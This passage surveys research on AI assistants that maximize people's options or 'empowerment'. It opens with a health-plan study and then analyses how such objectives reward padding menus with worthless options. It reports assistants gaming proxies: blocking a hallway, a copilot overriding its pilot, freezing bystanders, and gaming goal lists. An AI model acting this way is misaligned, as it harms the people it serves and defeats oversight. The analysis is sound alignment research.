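*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examines a large US firm that let its employees choose among 48 health plans, which differed only in premium and cost-sharing. A plan's deductible is the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was financially worse than a similar plan with a high one, however much care the employee needed.

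Suppose one plan has a deductible of $1,000 and another has a deductible of $500, and both pay for everything after that. The second plan can save a patient at most $500 a year. If its premium is $700 a year higher, everyone who chooses it loses money, from $200 for a very sick employee to $700 for a healthy one.

Most of the 23,894 employees in the study chose a plan that was dominated in this way, and their excess spending equalled 24 per cent of the premiums for those plans. Employees on lower incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most people did not move to a better plan the following year.

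People chose dominated plans mostly because they did not understand how insurance works. The three economists used hypothetical choices to test whether the 48-option menu was to blame, and found that its size and complexity were not the main cause. An informed dislike of high deductibles was not the main cause either. Shortening the menu would therefore help little if the dominated plans stayed on it.

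These results are a problem for the view that a worthless option adds freedom of no value and is otherwise harmless. Thousands of people chose a dominated plan, which no reasonable preference about money would select, and it cost them money. The quarter of respondents in the hospital-menu survey who preferred the plan without the dreadful hospital therefore had some reason for their preference.

Neither of the regulators' remedies would have protected these employees. Verification removes options that exist only on paper, but anyone at the firm could enrol in a dominated plan. A difference test removes near-duplicates, but a dominated plan can be very different from the better one. In the invented example, a patient with large bills pays $500 a year less out of pocket under the worse plan, or about $42 a month, which is more than twice the gap Medicare used to require. Removing the plan requires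 a separate check of whether another plan on the menu costs less at every level of medical bills. When plans differ only in money, an employer can do this with a spreadsheet, without knowing anything about its employees' tastes.

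## Experiments with artificial agents that maximize another's choices

A machine that helps someone cross a room or write a program seldom has a test as simple as the employer's check for dominated health plans. It usually has to guess the person's goal from their behaviour. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) notes that the guess can be wrong if the person acts less rationally than the machine assumes, or if their real goal is not among those it considers.

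Some designers have built assistants that ignore a person's goals and try to keep their options open. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, base the idea on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to need the same things, such as resources, to reach them. They cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action leading to more future states serves most possible goals better than one leading to fewer. A particular person's goal may be an exception, so more choice is likely to help but not certain to.

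This is the economists' argument for flexibility, except that the assistant is the one who doesn't know what the person will want.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure that many of these assistants use. They wanted a general motive that could guide an animal or a robot in any surroundings, and they took a hint from the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is better off on average. But two moves can have the same result, and one move can have several, so counting moves is not enough. They measured how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

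empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions of A.

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses after the last one. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that S reveals about A.

A robot with four buttons that each open a different door has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if none of the buttons works, it is 0. Unreliable buttons also lower empowerment. A robot with two buttons, each of which opens the other's door one time in ten, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

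When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. It therefore ranks situations in the same order as the counting rule does when each of those outcomes is treated as an option. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as quantifying "the options available and visible to the organism".

Exact duplicates and nominal options don't add to this count, but worthless options increase it. The 2005 paper gives the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it can see. A process that maximizes empowerment will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

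The problem of deciding which options count as distinct also arises here. Turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result if the agent senses only the page, but different results if it also feels its hands.

### Three measures of another agent's choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn to help just by watching. They looked for a simpler measure than empowerment, which requires a list of the other agent's possible actions and a simulator in which to try them. In their experiments, one program, the leader, has already learned to pursue a reward, and a second program, the assistant, never learns what that reward is. The assistant's reward is an estimate of how much choice the leader has now and later, with later choice discounted.

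They propose three estimates:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of those states, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each. It is high when the leader is about equally likely to end up in many different states.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move.

Discrete choice is in effect the counting rule. Entropic choice is never greater than the logarithm of discrete choice. Immediate choice equals entropic choice one step ahead if every move leads to a different state.

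All three measures depend on how the leader tends to behave. A leader that always made the same move would have a discrete choice of 1, however many other moves were available. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the leader is more likely to make better moves but could make any available move.

The state of the world includes the assistant's own position, so an assistant could have raised entropic choice just by moving unpredictably. To prevent this, the researchers measure the entropy of the state given the assistant's actions, so that the assistant gets no credit for its own unpredictability.

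### Doors, apples and pursuers

The simplest tests use a small grid, where the leader earns a reward by reaching an apple. In one test, a door blocks the leader's way and stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. The assistant learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. When it looked only a short way ahead and discounted the future heavily, it did nothing useful and the leader failed to reach the apple.

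In the other test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow hallway, so the leader needs no help. Some assistants got in the way. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the assistant stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had fewer moves inside. This kept more moves available to the leader but stopped it from reaching the apple.

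Combining a horizon of 12 steps with a high weight on the future solved both problems, and Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend settings of this kind. The leader can walk back out of the hallway within 12 steps, so entering it reduces the leader's measured choice only a little. But the researchers could tell which settings worked because they knew where the apple was. The settings of an assistant that doesn't know the goal can't be checked this way by the assistant itself. The assistant designed by Du and colleagues was also sensitive to its horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, only 2 led it both to open the door and to stay out of the hallway.

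Three further environments gave better results. In one, a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first compared a cooperative partner with one that moved at random. With the cooperative partner, the leader had 55 per cent of its maximum immediate choice and earned 94 per cent of the maximum reward. With the random partner, the figures were 19 per cent and 4 per cent. They then trained an assistant to raise the leader's immediate choice. The leader did about as well with this assistant as with one trained on the leader's own reward, and far better than with one that acted at random or one that tried to visit as many states as possible.

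In a game of tag, three assistants trained to maximize the leader's choices learned to intercept its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the assistants shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the measure of choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes mostly when a pursuer catches it.

In the last environment, which has no map, the assistant receives one unit each of three goods every round and gives them to two consumers or throws them away. Each consumer dislikes one of the goods and picks at random between the other two. When the assistant handed out goods at random, consumers failed to get what they reached for 34 per cent of the time. Assistants that maximized discrete or entropic choice cut this to between 7 and 8 per cent, and one trained directly on the failures reached 8 per cent.

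In foraging and tag, the proxy stayed correlated with the true reward when the assistant maximized it, unlike in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. In the hallway, the correlation held only with some settings.

### What the formulas reward

The formulas allow other ways to raise the score that Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments did not show. The table applies each one to a leader looking one step ahead. Its figures follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

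| Leader's situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice (bits) | Immediate choice (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves to four places, equally likely | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same moves, one with probability 97%, the others 1% each | 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Four equally likely moves, two of them to the same place | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Four equally likely moves that do nothing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
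| One move, which leads to one of four places at random | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the leader has the same four moves as in the first but strongly prefers one of them. Its entropic choice and immediate choice are almost 90% lower. These two measures therefore reward an assistant for keeping the leader undecided.

An assistant could raise the score helpfully, by offering several equally good options, or harmfully, by taking away the leader's favourite. If the assistant blocks the move that the leader makes 97 per cent of the time, three equally likely moves remain, and the score rises from 0.24 to 1.58 bits. Entropic and immediate choice thus violate weak monotonicity, because adding an excellent option can lower the score. An optimizer that exploited this by removing good options would do more harm than one that padded the option set, since padding leaves the good options in place.

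The quality of the options affects the score only when some are better than others. A leader that favours better moves will choose evenly among four equally excellent moves or four equally pointless ones, so both situations score 2 bits. Sen raised the same objection to counting options, which rates three dreadful options as highly as three wonderful ones.

Immediate choice also counts nominal options in full, so a leader pressing at random among four buttons that do nothing scores 2 bits. Discrete and entropic choice avoid this fault but count random outcomes as choice, as the last row shows. An assistant could raise both measures by steering the leader onto ice, where it might slide anywhere. This would not raise empowerment, because the leader's actions would not determine where it ended up.

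### Helping people land spacecraft and cook

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, with a weight the designer chooses. Their example is a robot that controls four doors. Opening all four is no better than opening two, because one door is too small for the person and another leads to a place they can already reach.

In their simulations, heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person was going. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the empowering assistant always got the person to the goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also always succeeded if the real goal was one of them, and it took fewer steps (an average of 2.6, against 4.8). Its success rate fell to 55 per cent if the real goal was not on the list, and to 50 per cent if it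 treated every space as a possible goal. The goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, then waited for more information from a person who could no longer move.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a difficult game of landing a spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. The players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included a bonus for empowerment, and 17 per cent of the time without it. When they set the weight on the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since landing would end the craft's ability to go anywhere else.

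True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the copilot used the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. Like the measures of range discussed earlier, variance favours extremes. Two equally likely positions 10 units apart have a variance of 25, while eleven spread evenly across the same distance have a variance of 10.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for larger problems. It uses effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how that person actually behaves. In a cooking game with a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant using this method, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method.

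They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that people's rewards are spread uniformly over all possible states, so, like the probabilistic defence of counting, it does not cover an assistant that creates states nobody cares about.

Myers and colleagues warn that reaching a goal may reduce a person's options. A couple with a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them having one. Letting the assistant look further ahead solved this problem in the hallway, because the leader could come out again, but it would not help with a landing or a child, where the lost options do not come back.

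### Language models that stop at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long passage that begins well and then solves the wrong problem. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

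To prepare the training data, they took existing programs, cut each at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. They justify this with the inequality

I(next word; future text) ≤ H(next word),

where H is entropy. If the next word is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over what follows, so the assistant may as well type it.

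In simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the new assistant than with one given ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
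| Would enjoy using it more (share of participants) | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but its suggestions were fewer and about half as long, so the study cannot separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of interrupting less. But in the simulations, the trained assistant beat an untrained one limited to 10 tokens, which suggests that brevity is not the whole explanation.

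The inequality holds in only one direction, so a word can be hard to predict without mattering. A programmer may be equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", and the program will work the same either way. The method treats this choice between near-duplicates as worth leaving to the programmer, just as it treats a choice between two algorithms. That does little harm here, because the assistant learns to reproduce passages from existing programs. It isn't rewarded for making the programmer's later choices more numerous or less predictable, so it has little opportunity to pad the set of options.

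### Bystanders who lose influence

Most of these assistants serve one person or one simulated leader. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander who shares the space but whose options do not count towards the assistant's reward. By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random.

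The researchers generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four sets of powers the assistant might have. In each grid, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
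|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but it made a large difference when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and uses its power to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment gains less by freezing the bystander.

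Even so, maximizing the user's options reduced the bystander's influence in more than a quarter of the grids in every condition. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because freeing the bystander would not have given the user more options.

In that last case, the bystander lost influence only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

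Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Adding the scores also requires deciding how much each person's options should count.

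### No assistant could invent an option

None of these experiments let an assistant create worthless options for someone else. The assistants opened doors, moved boxes, chased off pursuers and completed code, but the designers had fixed the possible states in advance. The agent in Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) did alter its surroundings, but to increase its own empowerment.

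The environment with three goods came closest, because the assistant could give a consumer the good it disliked. This would not have raised the score, since the consumer would never use the good and the consumer's later states would be no more varied. The assistant also could not produce unwanted goods in bulk, because the supply was fixed at one unit of each good per round.

Counting options works particularly well in the grids. In Du and colleagues' simulations, the goal appeared at a random location, so each extra space a person could reach might be the one they needed. A small grid also has few spaces, which limits the score much as a cap would. In the budget model, by contrast, worthless jobs were cheap and plentiful, so the optimizer padded the option set with them.

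*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can reward padding a person's options with useless ones, though no one has trained an agent to demonstrate it. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and a board of seven switches that affect none of them. An assistant can make either the goals or the switches respond to the person, but not both.

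Over three steps, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. If the goals respond instead, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore activates the switches and leaves every goal out of reach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that counts goals and gives the switches no credit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but counting only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did in 2005, still favors the switches, with 64 final states to the goals' five.

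Effective empowerment offers some protection, because switches that a person ignores do not raise it. But the protection depends on how people behave when nothing useful works. If they press all eleven buttons at random (the seven switches and the four dead goal buttons), their actions generate about 8.2 bits over the three steps. People who each pursued and reached one of four equally likely goals would generate only 2 bits. The leader in Franzmeyer and colleagues' model would press at random here, because it chooses among its moves with equal probability when all of them are equally useless.

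Researchers could test this by giving an assistant two kinds of action, one that opens a blocked route and an easier one that adds a switch connected to nothing. The number of possible switches would have to be unlimited, as it nearly is for an assistant that writes software and can add another menu setting with almost no effort.

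## An AI objective that counts the goals people can attain

An assistant has no reason to add switches connected to nothing if its score counts only goals that people might pursue. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, develop this idea in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their focus on what people are able to do comes from Sen's capability approach, and much of their mathematics comes from social choice theory.

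Heitzig and Potham's AI system, which they call a robot, is not given people's actual goals and does not infer them. They argue that people's goals change and that behaviour is an unreliable guide to those goals. The robot has a list of goals a person might have, a model of the world, and a model of how the person would act to pursue each goal. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make the robot useful as well as safe.

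### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they wanted. Jill's goal of being an engineer, for example, is the set of all states in which she has an engineering job. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. C is 1 if the present state satisfies the goal, and 0 if the present state is final and does not satisfy it. Otherwise, C is the average of its values over the states that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A goal that Jill would certainly reach in three steps therefore has C = γ³.

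A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal on the list and ζ is a number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The examples below ignore delay and treat each final outcome as a separate goal, as their own example about menus does.

If Jill can attain any one of k goals for certain, each C is 1, so her power is log₂ k. Four such goals give 2 bits and eight give 3. A nominal option has a C of 0 and adds nothing. When ζ is 2, a goal she would attain half the time adds a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one. The measure also gives a sensible result for Sher's shared bicycle, since each place the rider can reach two-thirds of the time counts as 4/9 of a place.

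The argument for setting ζ at 2 is based on symmetry. If there are two possible outcomes, someone who can bring about either has 1 bit of power, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If a coin toss decides, each C is 1/2, the sum of their squares is 1/2, and the person has −1 bit. Chance is then as far below zero as full control is above it. This symmetry is neat, but it is a weak reason to choose a number that largely determines how many options the robot will offer.

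### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from seven axioms:

1. **Neutrality.** Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
2. **Monotonicity.** Making any goal more attainable increases power, and does so without jumps.
3. **Independence.** A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them offers more power.
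4. **Unreachable goals.** Adding a goal to the list changes nothing if the person has no chance of attaining it.
5. **Reliability.** Taking some probability from a less attainable goal and giving it to a more attainable one increases power.
6. **Delay.** Discounting every goal by the same factor leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
7. **Composition.** If two parts of life do not affect each other, the person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each.

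The first four axioms imply that power increases with a sum over goals, where each goal contributes some function of its C. The reliability axiom makes this function curve upwards, and the delay axiom then forces it to be C^ζ with ζ above 1. Composition brings in the logarithm, which makes the power from independent choices add up. For example, someone who can choose among four jobs and, separately, eight flats has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 8.

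Neutrality takes the place of no-choice indifference by giving any single goal that a person is certain to attain the same score, log₂ 1 = 0, whether the goal is engineering or dishwashing. Neutrality is stronger than no-choice indifference because it makes all sets of k certain goals tie without an independence axiom. Together with monotonicity, it yields the counting rule for goals that people are certain to attain.

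Counting goals is an odd result for a proposal that starts from Sen, a critic of the counting rule. Heitzig and Potham's reason is that a robot with no beliefs about what people want has no basis for ranking their goals. This resembles the defence of counting for an observer who knows nothing about preferences. But here the designers have chosen to keep the robot ignorant, even though they expect to draw the list of goals from large language models, which contain a good deal of information about what people generally want.

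Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have least. At its standard setting, if two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. Further formulas combine the result over time and over uncertain futures, and penalise risk and periods of low power.

### How many options the robot would offer

The objective differs most clearly from empowerment when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot offers k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of error in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(β × value). The option the person wants has a value of 1 and the others 0, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The chance of picking the right one is then

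C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

The same holds for each of the k goals, so

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C.

The first term grows with the menu and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so the best menu size is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one wanted | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
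|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 91% | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Empowerment here is log₂ k, where k is the number of options, and it keeps rising with k because its definition ignores human error. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

Their own robot stops at 19 options, but this chooser would still get the wrong thing 47 per cent of the time. When ζ is 2, the best menu leaves any reasonably accurate chooser, not just one with β = 3, with only a little more than an even chance of getting what they want. For β = 3, raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to about ten options and raises the chance to 69 per cent. The length of the best menu is even more sensitive to β. It has two options when β is 1 and about 147 when β is 5, so the robot needs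 a good estimate of how often people slip. In the model, only the number of options matters, but the evidence on choice overload suggests that how hard they are to compare matters too.

Accounting for human error has other desirable effects. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. Asking for one confirmation raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once and then obeys. The robot also has a reason to label its buttons. With two unlabelled buttons, a person can only guess, and their power is −1 bit. Labels can raise it to 1 bit. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases, because it depends on what the buttons do, whether or not the person knows.

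The two measures can also rank situations differently when people make no mistakes and every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the person's power to attain goals, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58.

### Nineteen worthless outcomes

The formula for the best menu contains β and ζ but no term for what is on the menu. Under the equations, 19 worthless outcomes score 2.40 bits, the same as 19 good ones, though Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this case. Four worthless outcomes score 1.60 bits, more than three good ones, which score 1.31.

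In the earlier example of the worker with one job and a budget of 12, the robot would spend 9 to add 18 worthless jobs and then stop, whereas the optimizer following the counting rule added 24. Human error thus limits the length of the menu much as a cap on the count does, and it gives the robot no more reason than a cap does to prefer a good job.

Padding also does more damage here than under a plain count. Suppose a person has three good options and the robot adds 16 worthless ones. The person's measured power rises from 1.31 to 2.40 bits. But under the robot's own model of human error, someone who wants one of the good options now gets it 53 per cent of the time instead of 91, and gets a worthless one 42 per cent of the time. The model probably exaggerates this, since it assumes people are as likely to choose a terrible option by mistake as any other wrong one. The worry is still reasonable,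 given how many employees chose health plans that were worse in every case.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of the approach in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is the only simulation of the approach, and it could not have revealed the problem because every open cell already counted as a possible goal and the robot could not create more.

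### Weighting the goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest several changes and safeguards. The most relevant to padding is to weight each goal by an estimate of how likely people are to have it. The robot would start out ignorant and update the weights as it learned. They describe this as a middle ground between a robot that only empowers people and one that only tries to give them what they want.

Weighting would deal with most worthless outcomes, even if the weights were inexact. If a good goal has a weight of 1, then 19 worthless outcomes outscore three good ones only if each has a weight above about 0.47. If the person already has the three good options, adding a worthless one raises the score only if its weight is above about 0.28, because each extra option makes the person more likely to miss the good ones. This is an advantage over additive rules, under which any positive credit was enough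 once worthless options became easy enough to add. But the advantage shrinks as people become more accurate. At β = 5 the threshold for adding a worthless option falls to 0.04, and for someone who never makes mistakes it is zero.

Weighting, however, gives up neutrality. It also brings back the familiar problems of rules based on preferences. A ban hardly lowers the score once people like Bob have adapted to it, and a robot could raise the score by changing what people want.

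### Maximizing less

The robot maximizes softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(b × score), where b sets how strongly it favours high scores. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, and they fear that always taking the highest-scoring action would drive those aspects to undesirable extremes. If b is too low, however, the robot will often take actions that the measure correctly identifies as disempowering.

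Suppose the robot must choose between offering three good outcomes and offering 19 worthless ones, and only the person's present power counts. It offers the worthless menu 68 per cent of the time with b = 1, and 98 per cent with b = 5. The 2025 simulation also set b to 5, but used a slightly different formula. Even with b = 0, the robot offers the worthless menu half the time. If it has dozens of ways to pad a menu and only one way to improve it, choosing at random will mostly produce padding.

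Soft maximization works better when a score is roughly right in ordinary conditions and wrong only at extremes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little designers convey about the true goal, some proxy will improve on present performance if a soft constraint keeps the agent close enough to a baseline. But the theorem does not imply that every proxy will, and a count of goals is wrong even in ordinary conditions when it ranks four worthless outcomes above three good ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that optimizing an unreliable reward less strongly does not make it reliable.

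### Using the measure as a constraint

A robot could instead pursue another aim, such as helping its user, as long as people's long-term power does not fall. In one version, Heitzig and Potham would permit an action only if its expected result is at least as good as keeping everyone's combined power at its present level from then on. They warn that a constraint of this kind may sometimes rule out every available action.

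A constraint removes the incentive to add worthless options for their own sake, since the robot gains nothing by exceeding the required level. But it does not protect the options people already have. The robot could replace three good outcomes with three worthless ones, and the person's power would still be 1.31 bits. With β = 3, a hundred options score 1.51 bits and four score 1.60, so the constraint would also let the robot remove 96 of the hundred and choose which four to leave.

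A stricter constraint could require that no goal become less attainable. This would prevent both abuses, but it would also stop the robot from adding a fourth good option to three, because the chance of getting each original option would fall from 91 to 87 per cent.

### Testing the list of goals

The menu example treats every final outcome as a separate goal, but the axioms require only that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal. A single broad goal, such as having a job that hardly anyone wants, could cover all the worthless jobs. A robot serving someone with three good options would then add one worthless job and stop, because a second would lower the score. So the objective's resistance to padding depends heavily on how someone divides outcomes into goals.

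Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list is open to mistakes and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They consider making every possible state a goal, which would leave no separate list to tamper with. But this would bring back the problem of the board of useless switches, since each setting would become a goal. It would also make the score depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. If the model recorded the specks, a robot could multiply someone's goals by letting them rearrange the dust. The 2025 paper had rejected single-state goals partly because they work poorly when the model becomes more detailed.

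Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent testing of the whole approach, including the list of goals and the model's level of detail. They worry that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, a kind of "wishful thinking". Outside testers could catch a developer who had split one goal into twenty, or a robot whose model exaggerated what people could do. Testing alone could not settle whether two similar jobs are one goal or two. Testers would also have to repeat the work whenever the robot found a way to create outcomes that the list did not anticipate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of measure can game the choice of goals.

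Records of what happens to people can be used to check the robot's score with less reliance on its model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor that uses, among other things, the share of interactions in which people achieved the goal they were pursuing. In the example with 16 worthless additions, this share would fall from 91 to 53 per cent while the robot's own score rose. The monitor still depends on the list of goals, and it needs reliable information about what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training the robot on the monitor's results, because a measurement becomes unreliable when the system it measures is rewarded for it.
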